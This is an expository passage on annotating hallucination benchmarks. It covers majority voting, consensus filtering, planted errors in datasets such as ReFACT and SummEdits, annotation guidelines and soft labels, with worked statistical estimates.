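The final ratings are therefore not three independent judgements. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the second round could have pulled ratings towards the average, and say they encouraged the experts to remain critical. The second round would also have corrected some simple mistakes, which matters a good deal when one low rating can decide the label.

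Small differences between the experts' scores could still decide a summary's label, because the experts rechecked only large ones. Suppose 1,400 of the 1,600 summaries were truly consistent, and each expert independently gave 2% of them a score of 4 by mistake. About 82 of the roughly 300 summaries labelled inconsistent would then be wrongly labelled.

One of the systems gives a rough check on this because it only copies the first three sentences of the article, so its summaries can hardly contradict their source. Its average consistency rating was 4.98, so the experts took off about six points across 300 ratings. At least one of the 100 copied summaries, and perhaps six or seven, must therefore count as inconsistent.

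### A vote on basketball reports

The labels in these benchmarks do not show where the errors are. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) was an early attempt to produce a reliable list of individual errors. Three Mechanical Turk workers marked everything that was untrue in 21 reports of basketball games, which programs had written from match statistics. The standard was factuality, so a program's correct guess about a team's next opponent was not an error.

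To qualify, crowd workers had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test report. Of the eighteen people who tried, ten made no real effort, four failed, and one passed but did not continue. The remaining three were men aged 30 to 60 who regularly played or watched basketball, so they were arguably experts on the subject as well as crowd workers.

Thomson and Reiter first went through the marks by hand, treating "Boston Celtics" and "the Boston Celtics" as the same mark and correcting cases where an annotator had ignored the guidelines. They then settled only the remaining disagreements by majority vote. The manual review took a lot of time, but it kept real errors from being discarded just because annotators had marked spans of different lengths. In SHEEP, a dataset of texts about images, a majority vote on each character would have discarded most of the marked characters, because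 only one of three annotators had marked them.

The final list had 418 errors, about 20 per report. All three workers had marked 301 of them, and only two had marked the other 117. Thomson and Reiter looked at these 117 and found that in most cases the third worker had missed a real error.

These counts give an estimate of how good the workers were. If each worker independently catches a share *c* of the errors, all three mark *c*³ of them and exactly two mark 3*c*²(1 − *c*). Dividing one by the other gives

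3(1 − *c*) / *c* = 117 / 301

so *c* is about 0.89. At that rate the majority would find 96% of the errors, and the list would be missing only about 16. This is a far better position than 40% each. The estimate does assume that misses were independent and that all errors were equally easy to find. Errors that none of the three could recognise would not change the two counts at all, so there could be any number of those.

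Sometimes annotators agree that a sentence is false but not on which words are wrong. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, had the same three workers mark 90 reports for a contest in automatic error detection. One report praised a Toronto Raptors player called "Dwyane Dragic". Two workers decided the name should have been Goran Dragic, who played for the other team, and marked seven errors. The third decided the description fitted Lou Williams, who played for the Raptors. Under that reading the team was correct but seven of the numbers were wrong, and the third worker marked nine errors in total.

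The majority was right under the guidelines, which preferred the reading with the fewest errors. But Thomson and Reiter concede that, more broadly, it is unclear which reading is correct. The sentence is false, but there is no answer to what it should have said, because the program had no intention to describe a particular player. A vote can settle which marks go into the dataset, but the jury theorem gives no reason here to think that two votes are closer to the truth than one.

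The contest also produced evidence on whether a project needs three annotators. A team from Laval University had a program highlight possible errors and then asked a single annotator to mark the real ones. This annotator found 84% of the mistakes on the list agreed by a majority of the original three annotators, and 88% of the single annotator's marks were on that list. The annotator did best on wrong names, finding 92%, and much worse on wrong words such as "led" or "strong", finding 68%. The scoring treated the other 12% of marks as false alarms, but some may have been real errors that at least two of the original three had missed.

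### Averages and the Spearman–Brown formula

Researchers can also average the three answers and report the reliability of the average. Česnik and colleagues used three University of Ljubljana students, and the intraclass correlation was 0.605 for a single student and 0.821 for the mean of all three.

The second figure follows from the first. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* raters as

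*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.605 and *k* = 3, the formula gives 1.815 / 2.21, or 0.821. The increase comes only from averaging, not from further evidence about the students. The formula gives 0.88 for five students of the same quality and 0.94 for ten.

The 0.821 is the intraclass correlation for the average of the three answers, which for a yes/no question can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. To count 359 confabulations, the study had to turn each set of three answers into a single yes or no, but Česnik and colleagues do not state how they did this. If the students answered yes about 59% of the time, an intraclass correlation of 0.605 implies that they split on about 29% of the 608 responses, or roughly 174. Counting every response that got at least one yes would then give about 174 more confabulations than requiring all three students to say yes.

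Averaging does not remove a misunderstanding that all the raters share, and raters in SummEval seem to have shared one. Besides the experts, Fabbri and colleagues hired five crowd workers to rate each summary. The workers' agreement was 0.49, higher than the experts' first-round agreement. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of five such ratings has a reliability of about 0.83, slightly higher than that of the Ljubljana students' mean rating. Yet the workers' average ratings had a correlation close to zero with the experts'.

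One reason seems to be that the workers rated how good a summary was overall, whichever quality they were asked about. For example, one summary was factually correct but repeated itself, with phrases such as "camera camera camera". All three experts gave it a 5 for consistency and low marks for fluency, while the workers gave it an average of 3.2 for consistency. Averaging the workers' scores therefore gave a fairly stable measure of their overall impression rather than of the specific quality they were asked to rate.

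### Why three, and what five would add

Three is the smallest number of annotators above one that always produces a majority on a yes/no question. Two annotators can tie, and a fourth adds cost and makes ties possible again. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, uses panels of three in all its main experiments. It uses panels of five, seven and ten only for datasets on which people often disagree.

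Cost is the other reason to use three annotators rather than more. Thomson and Reiter paid each worker eight dollars per report plus Amazon's 20% fee, so two more workers would have added about 19 dollars to each report. They tried five annotators and found little effect on the results. If each worker catches 89% of the errors, a majority of three already catches about 96% of them and a majority of five about 99%, so adding two workers gains little.

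Some projects save money by starting with two annotators and bringing in a third only when they disagree. When the first two agree on a yes/no label, the third cannot change the majority, so the final labels are the same as if all three had judged every item. If the first two agree on 80% of the items, the project needs an average of 2.2 judgements per item instead of three. This method loses some information, because a third person might have objected to items the first two passed. The third annotator may also be less independent if they know the item is disputed. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a variant for their own test data, in which the first two annotators discussed their differences and a third settled only what remained.

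Larger groups are most useful when researchers want to study the disagreement itself. Three votes can split no more evenly than 2 to 1, so an item on which the public is evenly divided looks the same as one on which two thirds agree. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of how strongly groups of annotators are polarised, finds that estimates improve steadily up to about 20 annotators per item and only slightly after that. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many raters researchers need for a dependable comparison on datasets about topics such as toxic language. The best number ranged from 9 to 100 per item, depending on the dataset and on how the analysis treated differences between raters.

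Those numbers come from questions on which people's values differ. For a claim that can be checked in a textbook, more votes usually help less than better checking. In the example with 100 false statements, where each annotator catches 40% of them, adding two annotators of the same quality would lower the number a majority catches from 35 to 32. If the project instead spent the money on training or a better reference, and this raised each annotator's catch rate to 60%, a majority of three would catch 65.

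## Keeping only the items on which three annotators agree

A majority vote gives every item a label, however divided the annotators were. Some projects leave out the doubtful items instead, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but changes which texts the dataset represents. ReFACT, the benchmark that the RNA example comes from, puts agreement ahead of size, though it takes some work to find out what counted as agreement.

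### How ReFACT was made

Wang and colleagues took their material from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit with over 23 million members. They kept well-rated questions and the best-rated answer to each, then dropped anything very short or long, which left 10,282 question-answer pairs.

The language model Gemma-2-27B then made answers false in one of two ways. For a negation, it reversed one factual sentence. For an entity replacement, it picked a technical term that did not appear in the question and swapped it for a wrong one wherever the answer mentioned it. The prompt required terms that people outside the field would find hard to judge. In an item about a frog that lives in salt water, for example, "osmotic equilibrium" became "osmotic disequilibrium". Tags around each change mark the error.

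Annotators read the question, the original answer and the altered one. They accepted the altered answer only if it was coherent, false according to scientific consensus and precisely tagged. In the final batch of 400, after the team had improved its prompts, 58% of the negations and 57% of the replacements passed. These rates measure how often Gemma wrote a usable falsehood when asked to, so they don't measure how often a model confabulates in ordinary use.

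The main release has 1,001 altered answers (527 negations and 474 replacements), each paired with its original. At a pass rate of 58%, the final batch would have supplied only about 230 of them, so most of the dataset probably came from earlier batches, which Gemma wrote with less refined prompts.

Wang and colleagues relied largely on the forum's votes and moderators to establish that the original answers were true, and they acknowledge that some may be inaccurate. If an original answer contains a mistake, a detector that flags it is marked wrong. Negating a false sentence also produces a true one, so an annotator who trusts the original could accept a correct answer as a confabulation.

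### Two of three, or all three

Wang and colleagues seem to use "consensus" to mean a majority vote on whether to include an item. In the dataset's repository they give the rule as "≥2/3 consensus", and in an earlier version of the paper they kept samples that at least two of three annotators considered valid. The limitations section of the published paper refers to a "three-way annotator consensus protocol", which sounds like unanimity. An answer that one annotator rejected has the same standing in the dataset as one that all three accepted.

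It is less clear how many people read each item. According to the earlier version, three independent annotators labelled every sample. In the final version, published in March 2026, agreement was measured on 100 samples that all three annotators labelled. All three may have read everything, with agreement measured on only part of it. Or they may have divided the rest among themselves, in which case most items had only one annotator and no vote. The repository also has a second file of 1,251 altered answers, each with exactly one error, but its short description of the checks does not resolve the question.

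An undated web page, *New Annotation Guidelines*, is probably a working version of the instructions for ReFACT. It does not name ReFACT, but it describes the same kinds of alteration, the same tags and the same annotation software. A swapped term had to mean something different from the original. "Great Expansion" failed this test, presumably as a replacement for "Big Bang", while "Great Collision" would have passed. Plausibility was only "nice to have", although Wang and colleagues' definition of confabulation requires it.

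To check a fact, annotators did one Google search and used ChatGPT to explain terms they did not know. If that was not enough, they skipped the item. Skipping also filters the items before anyone votes, because it removes claims that are hard to check. These are often the claims that would fool a reader.

Wang and colleagues call the items "expert-annotated". If these were the instructions, that description needs qualifying, because a person who asks ChatGPT what a term means is not an expert in that subject. Few people could be experts in all of the roughly ten scientific fields the dataset covers.

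### What an agreement of 72.56% implies

On the 100 shared samples, pairs of annotators agreed 72.56% of the time. If the judgement was yes or no, the formula for three annotators gives unanimous votes on about 59% of the samples and split votes on about 41%. With a pass rate near 57%, two annotators would agree about 51% of the time by chance, so kappa would be about 0.44.

These values are approximate. Three annotators judging 100 samples produce 300 pairs of judgements, but 72.56% of 300 is not a whole number of agreements (217 is 72.33% and 218 is 72.67%). Some judgements are therefore probably missing, perhaps because annotators skipped items. Also, the 57% is the share of answers that passed, which may differ from the share of "yes" votes.

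The kappa of 0.44 measures agreement on whether an answer is "valid", which covers falsity, coherence and tagging, so it does not show how well annotators agreed on whether an answer is a confabulation. If Anna rejects the RNA answer because the tags enclose one word too many, and Ben accepts it, they disagree about its validity but not about the biology. Separate agreement figures for the three conditions would show which one caused the disagreement. The low kappa is a minor concern if the cause was mostly tagging, but a serious one if it was falsity, because the annotators could see exactly what had changed.

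The same figure allows a rough estimate of what a stricter rule would have done. If all the annotators have the same accuracy, on both valid and invalid answers, and make their mistakes independently, 72.56% agreement means that each is right about 84% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a pass rate between 57% and 58% implies that about 59% of the altered answers were valid.

| Rule for keeping an answer | Answers kept | Invalid answers among them |
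|---|---|---|
| At least two of three accept it | 1,001 | About 50 |
| All three accept it | About 600 | About 3 |

Under these assumptions, about 400 of the 1,001 answers were accepted despite one annotator's objection. Requiring unanimity would have removed nearly all the invalid answers, but also about 350 valid ones. There could easily be more than 50 invalid answers, since annotators who rely on the same search engine and the same chatbot will share some mistakes. If most items had only one annotator, the same calculation gives about 120 invalid answers.

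### Dropping, discussing and marking as borderline

HELM, a dataset of ordinary model output, used a stricter filter than ReFACT. To build it, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, had six language models continue Wikipedia articles. Two annotators checked every sentence against Wikipedia and, when necessary, Google, without help from a chatbot. The dataset contains only the sentences that both annotators labelled the same way.

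HELM's models wrote freely, but the labels give a hallucination rate only for the sentences on which all three annotators agreed. Su and colleagues list 1,494 hallucinated sentences, but they give the total number of sentences as 3,342 in one place and 3,582 in another, and their counts for the six models add up to 3,437. The rate is between 42% and 45%, depending on which total is right.

The error rate among the statements kept can differ greatly from the true rate. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 statements were false, and each annotator caught 40% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. Two such annotators would agree on about 866 statements and flag only 18 of those, so the error rate would appear to be 2% when it is really 10%. The filtered rate could instead be too high if annotators flagged too much, or agreed more readily on errors than on correct statements. Readers can't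 tell whether the rate is too high or too low without the discarded statements.

HELM also has labels for whole passages, and a passage counts as hallucinated if any of its sentences does. If the team dropped a disputed sentence but kept the rest of its passage, a passage whose only error was in that sentence would count as error-free.

Annotators can also resolve disagreements through discussion. For *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) had GPT-4 insert errors into sentences from biographies in English, Arabic and Turkish. Two native speakers of each language saw the original beside the altered sentence and labelled the type of error, or gave a 0 if there was no error or the grammar was wrong. Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and 0.81 for Turkish. The annotators then discussed each disagreement until they agreed on a label.

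This procedure removes faulty items but keeps disputed ones. GPT-4 was asked to extract five sentences from each of 798 texts, 3,990 in total, and the final dataset contains 3,116 (78%). Both annotators presumably gave the missing sentences a 0, at least after discussion. The label of a disputed sentence may be the opinion of whichever annotator argued better.

Annotators for SummEdits, a benchmark of altered summaries, could report doubt. For *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), an annotator first confirmed that a summary was free of errors. GPT-3.5 then made many small edits to it, some harmless and some not, and the same person labelled each edited version "consistent", "inconsistent" or "borderline". The researchers encouraged annotators to choose "borderline" when unsure, and removed the borderline items, about 6% of the total.

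On items that several people had labelled, average kappa was 0.82 with all three labels and 0.92 after the researchers removed every item that anyone had called borderline. Some increase is unsurprising, because people are more likely to disagree about an item that one of them finds doubtful. Still, the increase was large given how few items they removed.

The 0.92 may not describe the whole benchmark. The researchers guaranteed a second annotator for only 20% of the items in each subject area. They could remove any other item only if its one annotator found it borderline. For example, one summary reported that employees of the European Commission were "forced" to delete TikTok from their work devices. The edited version, which uses "instructed" instead, is labelled consistent. Many readers would accept that label, but a second annotator might have called the item borderline. Projects with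 one annotator per text, such as the one by Sinha and colleagues, cannot filter on disagreement, though they could still use a label for doubt.

The items annotators are unsure about are not always the ones they disagree on. For *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of how to test automatic judges of AI agents, three annotators compared 150 pairs of items and rated how certain they were. Agreement was higher on the 41 pairs where all three were certain (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.545) than on the other 109 (0.270), but the annotators still disagreed often on those 41. They were stating preferences, and would probably agree more on questions of fact.

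### What the filter does to a detector's score

Keeping only unanimous items makes the remaining labels more accurate. If three independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, they all agree on 52% of items, and 98.5% of those labels are correct, compared with 89.6% for a majority vote on every item. A researcher comparing two good detectors may well prefer half as many items with far fewer mistakes.

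Leaving out difficult items may not hurt training much. *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2021) used tissue images that seven people had labelled. A program trained without the images on which only four or five of the seven agreed performed about as well as one trained on all the images. Leaving out only the images with a four-to-three split gave slightly better results than training on everything. The researchers' suggested explanation, that a program may not learn much from examples experts cannot classify, could also apply to text.

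The calculation with 80% does not carry over to testing, because it treats all items as equally hard. Suppose 500 answers contain an error, and half the errors are obvious and half subtle. Each annotator independently catches 95% of the obvious errors and 50% of the subtle ones. A detector catches 90% of the obvious errors and 50% of the subtle ones, so it finds 70% overall. Its score depends on the mix of obvious and subtle errors the researchers put in the test.

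| Errors in the test | Obvious | Subtle | Share the detector finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 250 | 250 | 70% |
| Errors that at least two of three annotators flag | 248 | 125 | 77% |
| Errors that all three annotators flag | 214 | 31 | 85% |

The detector is the same in every row. Its score rises because the filter removes most of the errors that the detector is bad at finding. All three annotators also mark about 31 of the subtle errors as correct. If the dataset keeps every unanimous item, it includes these errors as correct answers, so half of the surviving subtle errors have the wrong label.

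Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2013) measured an effect of this kind in image analysis. In *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, they compared programs that look for features such as landslides in satellite images or blood vessels in medical ones. Several people had marked each image, and the researchers combined the marks in different ways. Consensus voting favoured the more obvious features and made the programs look better than they were. The ranking of the programs also depended heavily on the method of combining marks, so filtering by agreement can affect how detectors rank as well as their scores.

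Their case differs a little from a consensus filter, because a disputed part of an image stays in the test and counts as background. But in both cases it is tempting to choose the method that produces the highest scores. Lampert and colleagues mention an earlier study that recommended keeping only what the annotators had in common, because programs then scored highest. That is a poor reason, since making a test easier also raises scores.

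In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), researchers used a model to filter out easy examples from two datasets. The stronger the model, the less the human annotators had agreed on the remaining examples. Agreement on the easy examples was consistently high. A project that keeps only high-agreement items will therefore probably end up with easier ones. The researchers suggest collecting more labels for disputed examples and having models predict the distribution of human answers.

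For hallucinations in particular, *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* includes results on DialSummEval, a set of dialogue summaries that three people had rated for consistency from 1 to 5. GPT-4 classified as consistent 2% of the summaries with the lowest average ratings, about half of those with averages between 3 and 4, and 88% of those with the highest. Removing the middle of the scale would make GPT-4 appear to be a much better judge, although those summaries are probably the ones for which people most need help.

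A project can keep its main labels clean and publish the disputed items separately, with each annotator's vote. Researchers could then report a detector's score on the unanimous items and show how it behaves on the disputed ones.

### Errors that somebody put there

Annotators in ReFACT, HalluVerse25 and SummEdits had a much easier task than annotators of ordinary model output. They had the original text for comparison, so they only had to verify that a known change had made the text false, rather than search for an error. This is also quicker and cheaper. SummEdits estimates that its method cost about 300 dollars per subject area, a twentieth of what a conventional benchmark would have cost.

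One experiment indicates how much seeing the unedited summary helps in classifying the edited one. GPT-4's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones) was 82.4% when it saw only the source document and 88.9% when it also saw the unedited summary. The estimate for people was 90.9%, but the annotators had read the unedited summary too. The fair comparison is therefore between 88.9% and 90.9%, and the extra information accounts for most of the apparent 8.5-point gap between GPT-4 and people.

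In ReFACT, by contrast, seeing both versions did not help GPT-4o. It was right 67% of the time when it judged answers one by one, but only 60% when it had to say which of two versions was false. In SummEdits, GPT-4 had a summary that somebody had already verified, while in ReFACT GPT-4o had to work out which version to trust. ReFACT's annotators had an easier task, since they knew which answer was the original and the tags showed them where to look. Their agreement of 72.56% therefore very likely overstates how well people would spot a confabulation in an unmarked answer.

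Those results also show that a filtered benchmark can still be hard. Gemma was told to make convincing changes, and the models Wang and colleagues tested, which newer ones have long overtaken, often failed to find them. GPT-4o located 66% of the negated sentences but only 47% of the replaced terms. About fifty invalid items are too few to account for that many failures.

Other inserted errors are so obvious that annotators need no reference to spot them. In *HalluVerse25*, one altered sentence credits a companion of Muhammad with a Nobel Prize in Physics, and another describes the film director Ingmar Bergman as the first director to discover life on Mars. *SummExecEdit* (2024) criticises earlier benchmarks, including SummEdits, because models tended to make several trivial edits to the same text, making the errors easier for other models to detect. Planted errors may be clearer than natural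 ones even when people write them. The SHEEP annotators, who had no original text to compare, agreed more on errors that people had planted than on those in ordinary model output.

The choice of model to write the errors can also favour some detectors. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may recognise falsehoods it wrote more easily than other models do. Gemma-3-27B, a newer relative of the model that altered the answers, had the highest accuracy (71%) of the nine models they tested when judging answers one at a time. GPT-4o was the best at naming the error types in *HalluVerse25*, as Abdaljalil and colleagues expected, because a model from the same family had written the errors. Neither result proves favouritism, since both models were among the stronger ones in their tests. Researchers could check for it by having several unrelated models write the errors and comparing each detector's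 scores across them.

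## When the category itself is unclear

Suppose the reference is again the sentence about a cell separating the two strands of its DNA and copying each one. A model writes, "The cell makes a perfect copy of its DNA." Anna and Ben label this a confabulation, and Carla does not. All three know that cells copy DNA very accurately but sometimes make mistakes. They disagree about whether "perfect" is a false claim or an ordinary exaggeration, and the guidelines do not cover exaggeration.

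The votes are the same as for the RNA answer, where Carla missed a plain error. A majority vote labels both answers as confabulations, and nothing in the dataset shows that the annotators disagreed for different reasons.

### What a two-to-one vote can mean

When two annotators disagree and a third breaks the tie, the value of the third vote depends on the cause of the disagreement.

| Cause | Example | What the third vote does | What would help more |
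|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Carla skims past "RNA" | Usually corrects it | A second look |
| Missing knowledge | Only Anna knows that the double helix is DNA | Corrects it only if the third person has the knowledge | A textbook |
| An ambiguous text | "Cigarette" may or may not imply tobacco | Shows which reading is commoner | A label that allows both readings |
| A gap in the guidelines | Nobody has ruled on hedged mistakes | Puts a guess in place of the missing rule | A written rule |
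| A real difference over what counts | Anna takes "perfect" literally and Carla does not | Shows which view is commoner | A decision about the purpose of the labels |

Majority voting is best at correcting occasional slips. If each of three annotators independently slips on 5% of items, the majority is wrong on about 0.7%. Voting works badly when annotators lack the relevant knowledge, because the majority misses an error whenever only one of the three knows the fact that exposes it.

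A gap in the guidelines makes the labels inconsistent. Suppose that 60% of the available annotators would flag a hedged mistake. A randomly chosen group of three would flag it by majority vote 65% of the time, and two such groups would give the same mistake opposite labels 46% of the time. A fixed team of three would be more consistent, but its labels would depend on whom the project hired.

### What more votes can settle

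The best evidence on lasting disagreement comes from textual inference, a task in which people read one sentence and judge whether another follows from it. The task resembles judging whether a reference supports a claim.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, used sentence pairs from two collections, SNLI and MNLI. Five people had already labelled each pair as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or "neither". They chose the pairs on which the winning label had only three votes and collected 100 new votes for each. They then asked another 100 people about each pair in a sample of 200 from each collection.

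| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with only three of five votes for the winner | 1,514 | 1,599 |
| Majority of 100 differs from the old majority | 25% | 32% |
| Second group of 100 has the same majority as the first | 94% | 86% |

More votes did settle some cases. In one pair, a woman is on a bench wearing headphones, and people judged whether she is listening to music. Three of the first five said she definitely was, but 93 of the 100 new voters chose "neither". Voters stayed divided on other pairs. When asked whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", 50 people said yes and 50 chose "neither". For such a pair, the majority label is close to random however many people vote.

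Some labels may have changed because some of the new voters understood the task better than the original five, rather than because of the number of votes. The new voters had to pass a test and received corrections on clear examples.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such disagreement is just noise. They recruited 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If people differed only through carelessness or uncertainty, the ratings for a pair should gather around one value. To test this, they fitted one statistical model that allowed a single cluster of ratings and another that allowed several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back.

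One cluster was enough for most pairs, but about 20% had a substantial second cluster. For example, people fell into two groups over whether "swatting" something means hitting it forcefully. When the model used extra clusters, its predictions generally improved. A second cluster that reappears in new ratings is hard to explain as carelessness.

Raters disagreed more when they saw more context. In Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 for two words, 0.41 for two sentences, and 0.56 for a whole paragraph followed by a sentence. Some of the increase could be because longer texts are more tiring to read. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept the instructions light, so the 20% describes how people judge inferences without detailed rules. A project with good guidelines might well find that less disagreement persists.

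### The argument against majority labels

The jury theorem requires a correct answer, and it is hard to find one for "perfect copy". Anna, Ben and Carla agree about the biology, but defining confabulation as "factually incorrect" text does not settle whether to take exaggerations literally. If neither the facts nor the definition settles the matter, there is no correct answer for the vote to find, and the label "confabulation" means only that two of the three preferred the stricter reading.

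*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) makes this argument about labelled data in general. The question "What is the capital of Italy?" has one right answer, but if someone who is asked whether everything is okay replies, "I'm just mad at my agent", a reader could reasonably take that as either yes or no. Plank calls such plausible differences "human label variation" and distinguishes them from errors, such as lapses of attention. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the two views cannot both hold.

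Majority labels on borderline items can also distort comparisons between detectors. Suppose that exaggerations like "perfect copy" make up 10% of a test and that 60% of annotators take them literally and flag them. Majority votes among three annotators will then flag 65% of these items. A detector that flags every exaggeration will match the labels on 65% of them, and one that flags none will match on 35%. If the two detectors do equally well on the rest of the test, their overall scores will differ by three percentage points solely because most annotators took the exaggerations literally.

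The argument applies only where the definition leaves a case open. A split vote alone does not show this, because people also disagree about questions with definite answers, as Carla did about RNA.

### What guidelines can settle

When the definition leaves a question open, the people who run the project can decide the answer. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of asking for labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view, as in a survey, while in prescriptive annotation they apply one view set out in the guidelines.

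To compare the two, the researchers divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and each group judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. The last column below shows how often three members of each group would split their vote, on average, calculated from the group's agreement.

| What annotators received | Agreement | Fleiss's kappa | Split votes among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 | 39% |
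| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 | 41% |
| The definition and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 9% |

In hate speech labelling, detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the split votes, while a short definition removed none. The effect may be smaller for confabulation, because judging factual errors depends less on personal values than judging hate speech does. Still, the result suggests that a one-sentence definition of hallucination may not give annotators a shared standard.

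Projects with explicit rules about factual errors have also reported good agreement. Valjakka and colleagues had annotators follow the factuality criterion, and two people who independently labelled 300 answers reached a kappa of 0.81. *Halluscoring 2026*, which had verified answers and a rule for hedged mistakes, reported a kappa of at least 0.94. Neither study tried vaguer instructions on the same answers, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the rules.

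Two projects can also write equally clear rules that conflict. If a model writes "It looks like a bus" about a van, this is an error but not a hallucination under the rule in *Halluscoring 2026*. In SHEEP, "bus" is a hallucination, because Mickus and colleagues' guidelines exempt only the words "it looks like". High agreement within each project cannot show which rule is better.

A rule can even produce agreement on labels that hardly anyone outside the project would accept. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell how researchers sorted television programmes by violence. They focused on getting annotators to agree, and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Something similar could happen with confabulation. Annotators who had to take every word literally would probably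 agree on "perfect copy", but they would also have to flag "The heart never rests", because heart muscle relaxes between beats.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that no guidelines can cover every case. The content rules for Facebook's moderators were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, and even extensive legal definitions of hate speech can be interpreted in different ways.

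### Clear cases and the need for a decision

Defenders of majority labels can also point out that most cases are clear. Nie and colleagues selected only about 15% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in each collection's development set. Labels changed for 4% of the full set in SNLI and 5% in MNLI. A researcher who only needs to know whether a model hallucinates in 10% or 40% of its answers can probably accept that many changed labels.

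Unclear cases affect comparisons between detectors more as the detectors improve. Nie and colleagues found that the programs they tested were about 90% accurate on the pairs with the most annotator agreement and about 50% accurate on those with the least. Newer models have long overtaken those programs, but once every detector handles the clear items, the remaining differences in their scores come mostly from the items with the least meaningful labels.

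A program that warns users about confabulations must either show a warning or not, so somebody has to decide about "perfect copy". This is another defence of majority voting, but it supports a written rule more than a vote. A rule gives all exaggerations the same label, and outsiders can read it and object to it, whereas a majority vote decides each one separately and leaves no record of the reason.

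Researchers who want to know how readers differ don't need a single answer. Röttger and colleagues argue that a majority label defeats the purpose of descriptive annotation because it discards minority views. They also warn against projects that never choose between descriptive and prescriptive annotation, since the resulting labels neither record a range of opinion nor follow one rule consistently. A hallucination dataset with a loose definition and a majority vote has this problem.

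### How much disagreement is error

Researchers have begun to count wrong labels and ambiguous items separately. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) rechecked 1,749 items from datasets used to test fact-checking programs and found that 117 (6.7%) had a wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The ambiguous items went into a set called GrayFacts. The other set, ClearFacts, includes a corrected item only if both annotators agreed that the original label was wrong.

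Some items in GrayFacts required knowledge that the document did not contain, such as that H₂O is water or that *g* in physics is 9.8 m/s². In others, the document gave incomplete information, or the answer depended on how precisely a number had to match.

Many of these cases seem to come from gaps in the guidelines rather than lasting differences of opinion. A project could, for example, allow annotators to use school science or accept a number that is correct after rounding. Such rules might reduce the share of ambiguous items to well below 9.1%. Incomplete documents are harder to handle because annotators still have to decide how much to infer.

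Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether ambiguity belongs to an item or depends on how people are asked to judge it. They had 33 students judge chatbot responses to 720 prompts by rating the quality of each response from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choosing the better of two responses. The same two students judged each item both times. If ambiguity belonged to the items, the same items should have divided people under both methods, but the overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets.

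This suggests that rewording the question could remove many split votes, although it could also create new ones. However, two people can disagree about an item by chance, so the overlap would be imperfect even if the ambiguity came from the items themselves. Dsouza and Kovatchev also deliberately left "quality" undefined, which gave their annotators much more freedom than someone has when checking a claim against a source.

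*EVADE* (2025) describes a more direct test used in VariErrNLI, a textual inference dataset. Annotators choose a label and explain it in writing. In a second round, people judge whether each explanation supports its label. A label without a good explanation is probably an error, while two different labels with good explanations suggest that both readings are plausible. *EVADE* examines whether language models can write and check these explanations, which would make the method cheaper.

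### Keeping the split as a soft label

A project can record disagreement without explaining it by storing a soft label, the share of annotators who flagged the text. Two of the three annotators flagged "perfect copy", so its soft label is 0.67. SHROOM published these shares alongside the majority labels, and SHEEP stores one for every marked stretch of text.

A detector must give a probability instead of a yes or no to be tested against soft labels. For SHROOM, Mickus and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely the ranking of items by the detector's probability matched their ranking by the share of annotators who flagged them. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

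| Sentence | Share of annotators who flagged it | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cell copies its DNA." | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "The cell carefully copies its DNA." | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| "The cell makes a perfect copy of its DNA." | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| "The cell copies only one strand of its DNA." | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If a probability above 0.5 counts as a flag, both detectors match the majority label on all four sentences. But Detector A has a correlation of 1 and Detector B only 0.6, because Detector B is most confident about the two sentences that annotators disagreed about.

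Real entries differed in the same way. In one part of SHROOM, the teams SmurfCat and HaRMoNEE both had an accuracy of 0.814, but their correlations were 0.723 and 0.626. Skoltech's entry was slightly less accurate than the organisers' simple system (0.684 against 0.697), yet its correlation was much higher (0.674 against 0.403). The official ranking went by accuracy and used correlation only to break ties, so Skoltech finished near the bottom.

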